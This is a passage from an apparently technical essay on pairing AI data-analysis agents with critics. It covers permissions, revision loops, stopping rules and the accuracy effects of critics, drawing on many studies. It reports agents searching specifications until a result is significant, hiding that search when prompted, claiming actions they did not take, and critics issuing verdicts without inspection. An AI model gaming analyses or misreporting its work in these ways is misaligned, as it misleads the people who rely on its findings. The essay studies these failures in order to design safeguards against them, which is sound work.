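An evaluator that read the number of sign-ups and accepted only increases made no such errors, but only because of how Park and Choi defined an error. Their control task is better evidence. Success in that task meant meeting requirements visible in the files, such as having exactly three steps. The same judge accepted every change that met more of these requirements and rejected every change that didn't. Its mistakes on the first task therefore seem to come from missing information rather than poor judgement, although the experiment is small and uses one website.

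An out-of-band evaluator could count the members who tried Type X in March and the cancellations by the end of May, and compare both with the actor's figures. This would catch a faulty extract. But access to the original data can't confirm the causal estimate, because no source system records what those members would have done without Type X.

The measure of success in a source system can also be wrong. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose and the out-of-band evaluator counted an improvement, but the judge that read the files objected that the extra sign-ups would be unverified. Measurements from the source system and a critical reading of the work can therefore catch different errors.

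### An inspector that rebuilds the analysis

In AIRepr, a framework by Zeng and colleagues, an inspector rebuilds the analysis from the analyst's written workflow. The inspector receives even less than a judge with an evidence package. It gets only the workflow and a few necessities, such as the locations of the data files. It doesn't see the analyst's code or answer, so neither can influence it.

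Let W be the workflow, C_A the analyst's code and C_I the code that the inspector writes from W. The workflow is reproducible if and only if

C_A ≡ C_I

where ≡ means that both programs give the same result for the task, even if the code looks different. Behind this definition is a stricter ideal. If D is the task, including its data and background, and f_A and f_I describe how likely the analyst and the inspector are to write any particular code C, then

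f_A(C | D, W) = f_I(C | W)

The inspector, who sees only the workflow, should be as likely to write any given code as the analyst, who knows the whole task. The workflow must therefore include every detail that affects the code and nothing that would mislead the inspector. "Adjust for earlier viewing" would not be detailed enough if the analyst used the previous 28 days and the inspector used the previous seven.

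Zeng and colleagues tested 15 pairings of analyst and inspector models on 1,032 data-analysis questions. On average, reproducible analyses were correct 64.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for irreproducible ones. Some of this gap may exist because some questions are easier both to answer and to describe.

Feedback from the inspector also improved the workflows. On questions from published research, analysts revised or redid any analysis that failed the check, and the share of reproducible analyses rose from 43% to 59% for GPT-4o and from 55% to 72% for o3-mini. Across the tests, the accuracy of the redone analyses rose by about 4%.

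Reproducibility is still a weak sign of correctness. On the same research questions, two human analysts produced reproducible work 67% of the time, slightly less often than o3-mini at its best. But the humans answered 67% of the questions correctly, while no model exceeded 36%. On a set of simpler statistical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the five models (81%), but its workflows were reproducible only about half the time. A failed reproduction is a good reason to ask for a clearer workflow, but not to assume the answer is wrong.

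### When extra information leads to wrong rejections

A critic with more material has more to object to, and some of its objections will be mistaken. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found a striking case. Their system writes programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. It gives the model that writes each checker three kinds of help:

- a list of the evidence that the checker will receive
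- a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service
- nine principles for writing a fair check

On customer-service tasks, the team measured how well the checkers agreed with the official verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.787 when the model had the evidence list, the rules and the principles, but 0.250 when it had only the first two. A plain coding agent with none of the three reached 0.563. Without the principles, the extra information had led the model to add more checks, which rejected more correct work.

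Each configuration ran once, and removing the principles made little difference on a set of coding tasks. Still, generated checkers in general erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On one set of difficult computing tasks, the complete Veritas system accepted only 45% of the solutions known to be correct.

Removing either the list or the rules from the complete system also lowered agreement on the customer-service tasks, so the information itself wasn't harmful. The model needed instructions on how to use it. One principle is that a correct solution must pass even if it looks different from the expected one, and another is that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct work from incorrect work. Similarly, a critic of data analysis could be told to reject an analysis only for a fault that might change the conclusion, and to list smaller faults as comments.

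Two rules that accompany the evidence list would also suit a critic. The first is to give the recorded state of the system priority over the agent's account when they conflict. An agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so, and only the database shows what happened. Likewise, if the analyst reports that it excluded trial accounts but the executed query included them, the critic should rely on the query. The second rule is to declare a requirement unchecked if none of the available evidence bears on it. For Type X, the critic would report that the notebook can't rule out an unrecorded confounder, instead of inventing a test for it.

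### Permissions

The critic should be able to read the work and run code in a copy of it, but not change the original. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) give a good starting point for the critic's brief in *From Uncertainty to Action*, although they wrote it for agents that perform everyday tasks in simulated apps. In that study, the critic works in a copy of the apps, restored to their state at the time of the review. The brief tells it to stop pursuing the original task, check the work against the actual state of the apps, and "only read; change nothing".

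The critic then writes a critique under fixed headings that cover questions including whether the work meets the requirements and whether its statements are true. The critique ends with a one-line verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". If the verdict is "incorrect", the critic also suggests one better next step, which the original agent carries out.

The instruction to stop is useful because a model that has just read an unfinished task may continue it. The copy protects the original if the model ignores the instruction not to change anything. Li and colleagues didn't compare this brief with others, so its individual rules are sensible but untested precautions.

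For data analysis, the equivalent is a copy of the notebook, a read-only database connection, and a separate folder for the critic's output. The critic could then repeat the Type X analysis with a different trimming range without changing the actor's result. The run log should include the critic's runs too. Otherwise the critic could also report selectively, by trying 20 specifications and presenting only the one that overturns the conclusion.

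The critic shouldn't edit the specification, the diagnostic thresholds or the log either. If it made the changes it proposed, it would become the author of an analysis that no critic had reviewed.

Software should enforce these limits, since an instruction in a prompt can fail. The system built by Bouzenia and colleagues rejects any tool not on the list for the first stage. Park and Choi put their agent and the evaluator's data on separate networks. They started each run only after confirming that the agent couldn't fetch a secret text they had placed on the evaluator's server.

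A critic might not inspect anything even when it is allowed to. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, a critic based on the model Gemma made about three model calls per review, while one based on Qwen made 1.06. A critic that answers in a single call has probably given its verdict without inspecting anything. A workflow could check the log of the critic's own queries and reject the verdict if there were none.

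The critic should also inherit the data access of the person who asked the question. Suppose that person may see viewing records but not payment records, and the critic uses a company account that can open both. The critic might suggest that many non-triers left because their cards had expired. This could be a good objection, but it would reveal payment data to someone who isn't allowed to see them. With inherited access, the critic would list payment problems as an unchecked explanation, and the person could ask a colleague with the right permissions to check it.

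Using a critic from a different provider adds a privacy concern, because everything the critic reads goes to a second company. An organisation could share only the plan, the specification and the diagnostics with that critic, and use software on its own systems for checks that need individual records.

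## How the two agents exchange revisions and when they stop

After the critic objects to an analysis, someone has to decide whether to change it, and every change produces a new estimate. Netflix's critic recommends changes to the specification, but Chou and colleagues don't give a limit on the number of rounds or a procedure for objections the actor thinks are wrong. The version below adds both, using rules from other systems.

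1. Fix the plan. The principal writes down the question, treatment, outcome, confounders, main estimand and maximum number of rounds. After that, only the principal may change the plan, and the log keeps the old version.
2. Run. The actor turns the plan into a specification and runs the notebook. It may settle only what the plan leaves open.
3. Diagnose. Fixed code computes the diagnostics. Neither agent may change the code or its thresholds.
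4. Criticise. For each objection, the critic names the claim at risk, the evidence and a proposed change. It may write only its own report.
5. Revise or rebut. The actor changes the specification, narrows the claim or answers the objection in writing. It may not delete the objection.
6. Rerun. If the specification has changed, the loop returns to step 2, and the critic checks whether its original objection still applies.
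7. Close. When no serious objection is open, or the rounds run out, the critic certifies the claims, passes them with caveats or refuses. The principal may overrule the verdict but not edit it.

The critic leaves the edits to the analyst partly because it can't independently review a change that it made itself. This also lets the analyst reject a mistaken objection. Suppose the critic wrongly asks the analyst to adjust for hours watched in April. The analyst can reply that Type X may already have affected viewing in April. If the critic could edit the specification, the error would go straight into the analysis.

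A rebuttal should cite something the critic can check, such as a line of the plan or a diagnostic, because a plausible explanation alone can persuade a model to drop a correct objection.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* describes a working version of this exchange. It is part of a second system, built after the paper's experiment with 150 agents, that reruns published studies under many defensible specifications. A review agent sorts the faults it finds in the code into blockers, major findings and minor findings. Blockers go back to the agent that wrote the code, and no agent may use the results until every blocker is resolved.

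Across ten studies, the reviews recorded five blockers and about 40 major findings, and the system resolved or rebutted all of them in writing before it reported any result. Two of the faults would have produced plausible numbers. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and another had built a placebo test that the real effect contaminated. According to the paper, ten studies are too few to estimate how often the system raises false alarms.

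### Advice or a veto

Netflix's critic only gives advice, so the principal can still use an estimate that gets a poor grade. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which critics can veto work and stop it from going further. The company Isotopes AI uses this system for financial analysis. A planner writes the acceptance criteria, and the user approves them before any work starts. Critics then check the code, the charts and the final output, using a model from a different provider than the one behind the agents that write the code. When a critic rejects something, the team that produced it tries again under the same plan. After repeated rejections, the system asks the user for a new plan.

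In one session, the agents had to match nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses. The critic noticed that the first extraction had missed the invoice numbers from a healthcare supplier, and the agents needed four iterations to get them. Without the critic's veto, the code would have run normally and returned a table with those numbers left blank.

Over 522 sessions with real users, critics passed the first attempt in 130 and intervened in the other 392. Users rejected the final output in 41 sessions, or 7.9%. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues interpret this as a fall in the error rate from 75% to 7.9%, but neither figure measures errors directly. The 75% includes every session in which a critic intervened, so it counts false alarms as errors caught, and the team acknowledges it couldn't measure false alarms. The 7.9% includes only the faults users noticed.

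A smaller test had a known answer, a $40 discrepancy between invoices and expenses. The full system found it in 18 of 20 trials, and a single agent found it in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, and the two set-ups differ in much more than the veto. Nobody ran the same system with critics that could only advise, so these results don't show that a veto works better than advice.

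A veto seems best suited to conditions that anyone can check, such as whether an invoice has a number. In a causal analysis, the critic could reasonably block a result if a diagnostic is missing, the executed query contradicts the plan, or the run log has gaps.

A veto is riskier for matters of judgement. A critic can object to almost any observational study on the grounds that some unrecorded trait may explain the result, and the actor can never fully remove that objection. The critic would then either block everything or wait until the actor had made enough changes to satisfy it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect retries to correct false alarms, because later attempts converge towards approval. That is reassuring for a missing invoice number, but an estimate can become less accurate as the actor revises it to win approval.

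### When they still disagree

If the actor and critic still disagree after the last round, the report should give the principal both positions. For each open objection, it should state the claim at risk, the evidence on each side, the estimate under each position and, if possible, what would settle it. Suppose the critic wants to drop members who had used Type X before March, while the actor wants to keep them and adjust for their earlier use. The principal can probably ignore the dispute if the estimates are 4 and 5 points, but if they are 0 and 5, it is the most important thing in the report.

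Pressing the agents to agree can hide this information. In the experiment with 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 42% changed how they measured something after a round of written AI review, but the spread of their estimates hardly changed. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among those that converged on the same kind of measure, largely because they copied what they had seen. On one question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The paper found no analytical reason for either switch.

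Asking more models to vote doesn't settle the matter either. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that amounted to about two independent votes after accounting for shared errors.

Sometimes both positions are defensible. One of the ten published studies the second system reassessed tested a randomly assigned treatment. One model chose to compute p-values by redrawing the random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications was significant. A model from another company chose a resampling method, and 38% of its specifications supported the published conclusion. A principal who saw only one of these rulings would be far too confident in it.

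Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system sends such conflicts between critics to a human. None occurred in the 522 sessions, probably because each critic checked a different part of the work, so that rule remains untested.

### Finding an error does not repair it

The loop can also fail after the critic has made a correct objection. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the first complete solution, rebuilt the state of the computer at that point and scored it with the official test. They could then compare the results of the agent's own checks with the official result.

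The agents checked their work in 99.5% of the runs that reached a complete solution. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. By these averages, an agent would repair about 30 of every 100 wrong solutions. The repair rate ranged from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest.

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. Checking was still worthwhile, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last.

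These agents were checking their own work, so the figures don't measure what happens when a separate critic finds the error. Outside feedback does seem to help models fix errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked models to improve flawed responses with and without it. On naturally occurring cases, feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one, which still left nearly half of the small model's problems unresolved.

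*Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models feedback from a generator that had nearly complete access to the correct answers. The models still levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached, mostly because they failed to incorporate the feedback rather than because the feedback was faulty.

For this reason, in step 6 the critic checks its original objection against the new run instead of relying on the actor's statement that it has dealt with the objection. Suppose the critic objects that the query counts some members twice, and the actor removes duplicate rows from the wrong table. The code has changed and the actor's note sounds right, but the result still has more rows than distinct members.

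The tasks in the command-line test all had a solution, but a data analysis can also have faults that no revision can repair. For example, a placebo test may fail because nobody recorded how devoted members were to a particular game, and changing the settings won't supply the missing data. The loop should then end in a refusal or a narrower claim, because further rounds would only give the actor more chances to find a specification that happens to pass.

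### How the loop can create a finding

Suppose Type X has no effect and the comparison is fair. A test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. If every revision amounts to an independent new try, the chance of at least one significant result in k tries is

1 − 0.95^k

If no effect exists, an analyst agent that revises until the result is significant would still report one 23% of the time within five tries and 40% within ten, even if each specification was sound. These figures assume independent tests at the 5% significance level.

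Revisions of one analysis reuse the same members, so their results are correlated and the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for independent tries. For instance, if the test statistics of any two tries have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 10% after five tries and 13% after ten, which is still at least double the stated error rate.

The problem grows with the number of analyses. Chou and colleagues report that oci-agent has run more than 100 analyses a month since its release. If 100 analyses studied treatments with no effect, and each included one fair test at the 5% significance level, about five would give a significant result. With ten independent tests each, about 40 would give at least one.

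The formula accounts only for chance variation, which is small with millions of members. At that scale, specifications differ mainly in how much bias they leave in the comparison, so an actor that keeps the largest of ten estimates will tend to keep one of the most biased, and no correction to the p-value will remove that bias.

Agents can repeat an analysis with almost no extra effort. According to InfoQ, Netflix's workflow automates repeated analyses with slightly different parameters. This is very useful for a sensitivity analysis that reports all of them, but it would also let someone search for a welcome result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found that AI research systems sometimes choose methods by their test scores. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that they have automated calculating p-values but not judging whether a test is appropriate, has enough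 data or needs a correction for the number of tests.

### What prompted the revision

A revision doesn't add to this risk if the reason for it had nothing to do with the outcome. Covariate balance and overlap depend only on the members' recorded traits, X, and on who took the treatment, T. Suppose the actor rewrites the propensity model six times and stops when the groups balance, without seeing who stayed subscribed. Let S be the specification it ends up with. Since X and T alone determine S, and each candidate test has a 5% error rate for given X and T,

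P(false finding with S | X, T) = 5%

The actor would have had the same error rate if it had chosen S at the start. This argument fails if the actor uses the outcome to choose S.

| What prompted the revision | Example | Added risk of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Traits and treatment only | Overlap is poor, so the actor trims the sample | None from chance, but the estimate now describes fewer members |
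| A placebo outcome | Type X appears to affect viewing in February, so the actor adds a confounder | Some, because February viewing is related to who stays |
| A coding fault | The query counts some members twice | Little, if the agents look for faults just as hard when the result is welcome |
| The estimate | The effect is close to zero, so the actor redefines use of Type X as at least six days | Each such revision is another try |

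A revision can have a clear cause and still change the result a lot. One of the ten studies in *When AI Analysts Disagree* concerned a policy that changed on a single date. To test the result, the agents recomputed the effect at 172 false dates. The reviewer objected that most of the comparison periods around nearby false dates included the true date. This was a good objection whatever the result, and the agents moved the false dates further from the true one. The p-value for the median estimate then fell from 0.09 to 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper reports both figures, so readers can judge the revision.

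In oci-agent, the design diagnostics and the estimate appear in the same executed notebook, so the actor may have seen the estimate before it revises anything. If the actor then notes that poor overlap prompted the change, no one can verify the note, even if it is honest. Saving the estimate separately and releasing it only when the design is final would prevent both the actor and the critic from seeing it too early.

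### How far a prompt can move the conclusion

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* measured what happens when analysts search for a result. It used three datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have more consistent political views. For each dataset, every analyst received the same hypothesis and estimand.

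The experiment crossed four models with five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one assumed it was true. The fourth was an instruction to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and the fifth was a more forceful version that also barred the analyst from mentioning the search in its report. This gave 4,946 runs. A separate auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run, scored it on 13 aspects of method and screened out invalid runs.

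The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest, depending on the dataset. The two prompts that only stated a belief about the hypothesis gave fairly similar results, so an instruction to search did much more damage than a stated belief. The choice of model also affected the results, especially for the data on referees and programmers.

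The auditor passed 67% of the runs, well below the 86% given in *ForkSCOPE*'s summary of the work. It excluded 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts and 53% under the fourth. Under the fifth, an instruction to find support by any means and hide the search, it excluded 57%, so 43% still passed. Screening reduced the gap between the prompts but didn't eliminate it.

A critic in the loop would face a harder version of this problem. The auditor judged each run from that run's transcript, where a long search is often visible, but it couldn't detect that someone had started 20 separate runs and kept the best one. The run log therefore needs to cover all sessions on the same question and include the prompts. A principal should also ask "Does Type X affect retention?" rather than "Find evidence that Type X improves retention."

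The auditor also sometimes missed a much simpler error. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the analyst reported support for the hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. A few lines of code that compared the signs corrected these cases.

### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend their effort on refuting claims. In software, they say, iteration rules out wrong versions of a program because each new version has to pass tests. In data analysis, each new specification adds another plausible account of the same data, which only new experiments can rule out. People used to skip serious attempts at refutation because they took too long. Agents make these attempts about as quick as the original analysis, so a result should come with the best attempt to refute it.

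In a demonstration of how easily analyses diverge, two agents received the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other had to show no relation. Both succeeded with choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second found a score 0.005 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher).

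The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. It is still worrying that the agents reported opposite main findings from one dataset, but the example doesn't show that the data support opposite conclusions equally well.

It also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because the second agent was in effect a critic trying to break a claim. Suppose an effect is real and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the critic tries ten specifications and the tests are independent, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time (0.8^10), so the critic will find at least one "failure" 89% of the time. Trying to refute a claim therefore requires the same discipline as trying to support it. The critic should state each test before running it, log the result and explain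 why the claim would predict a different one. A failed placebo test meets that standard, but a non-significant result from a small subsample usually doesn't.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system that runs a sequence of tests on a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false findings. It converts p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 when the hypothesis is false. For a false hypothesis, the product of the e-values from successive tests has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the agent may stop at any time. This guarantee requires each test to be valid given the results of the earlier ones. Repeated estimates of one effect on the same members generally don't meet this condition, so oci-agent couldn't simply multiply e-values from its revisions.

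The claim that only experiments can rule out explanations seems too strong. In another study that *When AI Analysts Disagree* reassessed, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 failed a placebo test because they also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened. The test badly weakened the conclusion without a new experiment.

Fa and Culjak make a stronger case about confirming a cause. A reanalysis can expose a bad comparison but can't rule out all hidden traits. Netflix can't randomise who plays a game, but it could randomise who sees a promotion for one. If the promotion led many more members to play and retention didn't change, that would be evidence against the claim that Type X keeps members.

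### Rules for stopping

The first safeguard is a plan detailed enough to limit what the actor can change. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gave its agents the written specification of one human team that had analysed the referee data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result. But agents don't always follow a plan, even their own. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that the execution didn't match the plan in 7 of 39 research projects by Claude Code. Software should compare each logged specification with the plan and flag any difference.

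The log should also record what prompted each revision and whether the actor had already seen the estimate. The Isotopes system passes only the approved output, without the history of retries, to the agents that manage the work. This keeps their context short and does no harm when the task is to recover an invoice number. When the output is a causal estimate, however, the principal needs to know how many versions came before the approved one.

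A cap on rounds matters because each resubmission gives the critic another chance to accept a wrong analysis. Suppose the critic accepts a wrong analysis 30% of the time, independently in each round. If the analyst keeps submitting new wrong versions, the chance that the critic accepts one is 51% within two rounds and 83% (1 − 0.7^5) within five. A real critic's mistakes probably repeat from round to round, which would lower these figures, but more rounds would still raise the chance.

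Later rounds are also expensive. Among the 392 Isotopes sessions that needed retries, 40% needed one or two extra iterations, while the 28% that needed six or more accounted for 68% of the money spent on retries. Two or three revisions would be a sensible starting limit for a causal analysis, although no published study seems to have compared limits. The loop should end sooner if a round produces neither a new specification nor new evidence, but never because the estimate has become statistically significant. An analysis that reaches the limit with a serious objection unresolved shouldn't receive a certificate.

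When the data covers millions of members, the principal can also reserve a random half. The agents revise the analysis on the other half, then run the final specification once on the reserved members. This protects against a finding that arose by chance during revision, but not against confounding, which is the same in both halves.

Finally, the report should list every specification the agents tried, with the planned one as the main result. A reader who sees only "Type X raised retention by 5 points" won't know that the planned analysis gave 2 points and that six revisions gave between 1 and 5. An organisation can also have an agent list the defensible choices before anyone sees an estimate, as the system in *When AI Analysts Disagree* does. That system ran 1,755 specifications across the ten studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. In the study of the dated policy change, all 216 specifications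 gave a positive effect, which supports that direction more strongly than any single estimate could. The median effect was about half the published one.

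## When a critic improves accuracy and when it makes the analysis worse

A critic can fix a wrong analysis or spoil a correct one. If the analyst is usually right, even a fairly good critic can make the results worse, because most of the analyses it reviews are already correct.

### The net gain from a critic

Suppose that every analysis is either right or wrong, and let

- p be the share of analyses that are wrong before the review
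- s be the share of wrong analyses that the critic detects
- r be the share of detected errors that the actor then repairs
- f be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct analyses to which the critic objects
- h be the share of false alarms that lead the actor to spoil a correct analysis.

The change in accuracy is

net gain = p·s·r − (1 − p)·f·h

Take a critic with s = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and h = 0.3. If 20% of the analyses are wrong, the net gain is 0.060 − 0.024 = 0.036, and accuracy rises by 3.6 points, from 80% to 83.6%. If only 2% are wrong, the net gain is 0.0060 − 0.0294 = −0.0234, and accuracy falls by 2.3 points. The critic is equally skilled in both cases. It breaks even when the error rate is

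p* = f·h / (s·r + f·h)

which is 0.03 / 0.33, or about 9%.

These values are invented but plausible. The first two are close to the average detection and repair rates that Luo, Wei and colleagues measured in command-line agents. The other two can be compared with results in *LEDGE* (2026), which describes an image-generation system where a critic inspects images and an editor changes them. The baseline critic asked for edits to 7.3% of the images that were already correct, and 35% of those edits spoiled the image.

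The next table applies the model to two experiments that recorded what happened to right and wrong answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and several reviewers received the same solutions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models revised their own answers without outside help. The repair, spoiling and break-even rates are calculated from the published results.

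| Task and reviewer | Wrong before review (p) | Wrong answers repaired (s·r) | Correct answers spoiled (f·h) | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems, same model (Tanveer) | 48% | 19% | 6% | 24% | +6 points |
| Olympiad problems, model from another family (Tanveer) | 48% | 25% | 0% | 0% | +12 points |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 on itself (Stav and colleagues) | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 points |
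| Multiple-choice reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro on itself (Stav and colleagues) | 16% | 25% | 3% | 12% | +1 point |
| Expert-level exam, DeepSeek V3.1 on itself (Stav and colleagues) | 87% | 17% | 63% | 78% | +6.5 points |

DeepSeek gained 6.5 points on the exam even though it abandoned 63% of its correct answers, because it had so few of them. Many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the exam was multiple-choice. Haiku corrected a larger share of its errors and abandoned a smaller share of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell slightly because it started with a lower error rate.

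The model treats the five quantities as separate, but they are probably correlated. A better actor makes fewer errors, and those that remain tend to be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models got 94% of its answers right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker models corrected 27% and 29%. If the most accurate model had left all its correct answers alone, its corrections would have raised its accuracy by one percentage point, and spoiling just over 1% of those correct answers would have cancelled that gain.

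Causal estimates also aren't simply right or wrong. The Type X estimate can be slightly or badly biased, and a critic can be useful without changing it, for example by narrowing the claim. A team therefore has to decide how large an error counts as wrong before using the model.

### Accuracy, tokens and delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's data agent, which answers business questions, passes a potential final answer to a reviewer instructed to challenge every underlying assumption aggressively. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that this review raised accuracy by 6% on its internal test set but used 32% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and took 72% longer.

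The post doesn't say whether the 6% gain in accuracy is in percentage points or a relative increase. If accuracy started at 50%, it would have risen to 56% or 53%, respectively. The distinction matters little if the review brought accuracy to about 95%, the overall figure Anthropic gives for its agent, because accuracy without the review would then have been about 89% or 89.6%.

On the first reading, the review cut errors from 11 in 100 answers to 5. With the same starting error rate, the hypothetical critic above would have raised accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. That critic gets 30% of errors fixed, while Anthropic's review must have fixed at least 6 of the 11, or 55%, and more if it made any correct answers wrong. The post doesn't give the size of the test set or say how many correct answers the review made wrong.

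For every 100 questions, the review would use as many extra tokens as 32 unreviewed questions and produce about six more correct answers. Each additional correct answer would therefore take about as many tokens as five unreviewed questions. In Tanveer's experiment, the reviewer from another model family used about 24,000 tokens per additional correct answer, or 35 times what the solver needed for one problem. Review probably adds proportionally fewer tokens at Anthropic because an agent that searches a data warehouse already uses many before review.

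The review delays every answer, including those the agent would have gotten right without it. A one-minute answer takes about 1 minute 43 seconds with the review. Anthropic tried a cheaper reviewing model to save time, but it lost most of the accuracy gain and wasn't much faster.

Good reference material improved accuracy much more than the review did. Claude never answered more than 21% of the test questions correctly without "skills", which are written instructions and guides to the company's data, but exceeded 95% with them. When nobody kept the skills up to date, accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month. A team should update outdated documentation before adding a critic, especially because a critic that reads the same documents as the analyst may accept the same wrong definition.

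### The American Express study

In one study, a critic seemed useful when it reviewed only incorrect answers, but not when it also reviewed correct ones. The study, *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (Tan, Seng and colleagues at American Express, 2025), tested agents on 1,600 numerical questions about tables and text from financial reports. The critic commented on the analyst's answer, and the analyst then gave a final one. Both agents ran on the same model.

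Fatemi and Hu earlier reported that such a critic raised accuracy by about 5% on one of the two question sets and 4% on the other. However, they used an answer key to run the critic only on questions the analyst had got wrong. The critic therefore could not make a correct answer wrong, which removes the second term of the net-gain model.

Tan and colleagues ran the critic on every question and also tried two other agents. An "improved" critic decides whether to keep or change the answer, and if it decides on a change, the analyst chooses between the two versions. A calculator agent extracts the equations from the answer, computes them in Python and returns the results to the analyst. The table gives average accuracy over the two question sets.

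| Set-up | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| With the ordinary critic | 67.7% | 78.4% |
| With the improved critic | 69.1% | 79.3% |
| With the calculator | 77.7% | 82.6% |
| With the ordinary critic and the calculator | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| With the improved critic and the calculator | 75.8% | 82.7% |

The ordinary critic lowered accuracy by less than a point. It changed many answers, but it turned about as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. When combined with the calculator, it lowered accuracy by 4.0 points with the weaker model and 4.9 with the stronger one.

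Adding the improved critic to the calculator gave the stronger model its best score, but only by 0.1 points over the calculator alone, and it lowered the weaker model's score by 1.9 points. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from correct arithmetic. This is a reason to attribute oci-agent's accuracy to the notebook until someone measures the critic's contribution.

The improved critic's verdict gave some indication of whether the final answer was correct. On one of the question sets, the weaker model's final answers were correct 76% of the time when the critic had kept the original answer and 42% when it had proposed a change. A person with time to check only some answers could start with the ones the critic wanted to change.

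In later experiments, some critics did improve accuracy without an answer key. The 12-point gain in Tanveer's experiment came from a reviewer that saw every solution, right or wrong, but never the reference answers. Stav and colleagues found that self-review improved accuracy on all six benchmarks when they pooled results across models, though not for every model on every task. A critic can therefore help without being told which answers are wrong, as long as it leaves enough of the correct ones unchanged.

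### Company tests on easy tasks and data science

Two companies that sell tools for improving AI systems have published results showing larger changes. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on easy visual tasks fell from 98.1% to 56.9% after it criticised and revised its own answers five times, while its accuracy on hard tasks rose from 0% to 60%. OpenAI's o4-mini showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

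The experiment used 50 tasks, and the hard group seems to have been tiny. Three of Claude's hard tasks improved, and the rise from 0% to 60% would fit a group of five. Snorkel sorted the tasks by the model's first score, so some will have landed in the easy group through luck, and that group's average would fall on a second attempt even without criticism. Tasks on which the model scored zero could only stay there or improve. Rerunning the same tasks without a critique would show how much of the change was luck, but Snorkel doesn't report such a test.

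Repeated review could still explain much of the fall. If each round spoils 10% of the answers that are still correct and repairs none, accuracy falls from 98% to about 58% after five rounds. The invented critic, which spoils 3% of the correct answers each round, would reduce it from 98% to about 84% over five rounds if it also repaired none. This cumulative loss is another reason to limit the number of rounds, besides the risk that the actor searches for a result.

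Stav and colleagues' results don't support Snorkel's advice to skip criticism on easy tasks altogether. Self-review raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 97% to 100% on a logic task that involved finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The model could check a proposed solution by substituting the values into the formula. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, which are often harder to check, the model started at 84%, and self-review changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

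Snorkel suggests using the model's initial confidence as one way to identify easy tasks, and skipping review when that confidence is above 90%. This would work badly for a model as overconfident as the one that wrote Richardson's database queries. An error rate measured on past questions of the same kind would be a better guide.

Atla's *AI agent failures in DA-Code* (2025) is closer to the subject because DA-Code is a benchmark of data-science tasks. Atla had critics comment on individual steps while an agent based on GPT-4o worked on selected tasks from DA-Code and a customer-service benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini added little as critics, but human critics raised the completion rate by nearly 30 points, to between 80% and 90%.

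In one task, the agent had to sort fighters into weight classes and failed on some because its class boundaries had too few decimal places. After a person pointed out that the recorded weights had two decimal places, the agent corrected its code. This suggests that an agent can often fix an error once someone identifies it exactly.

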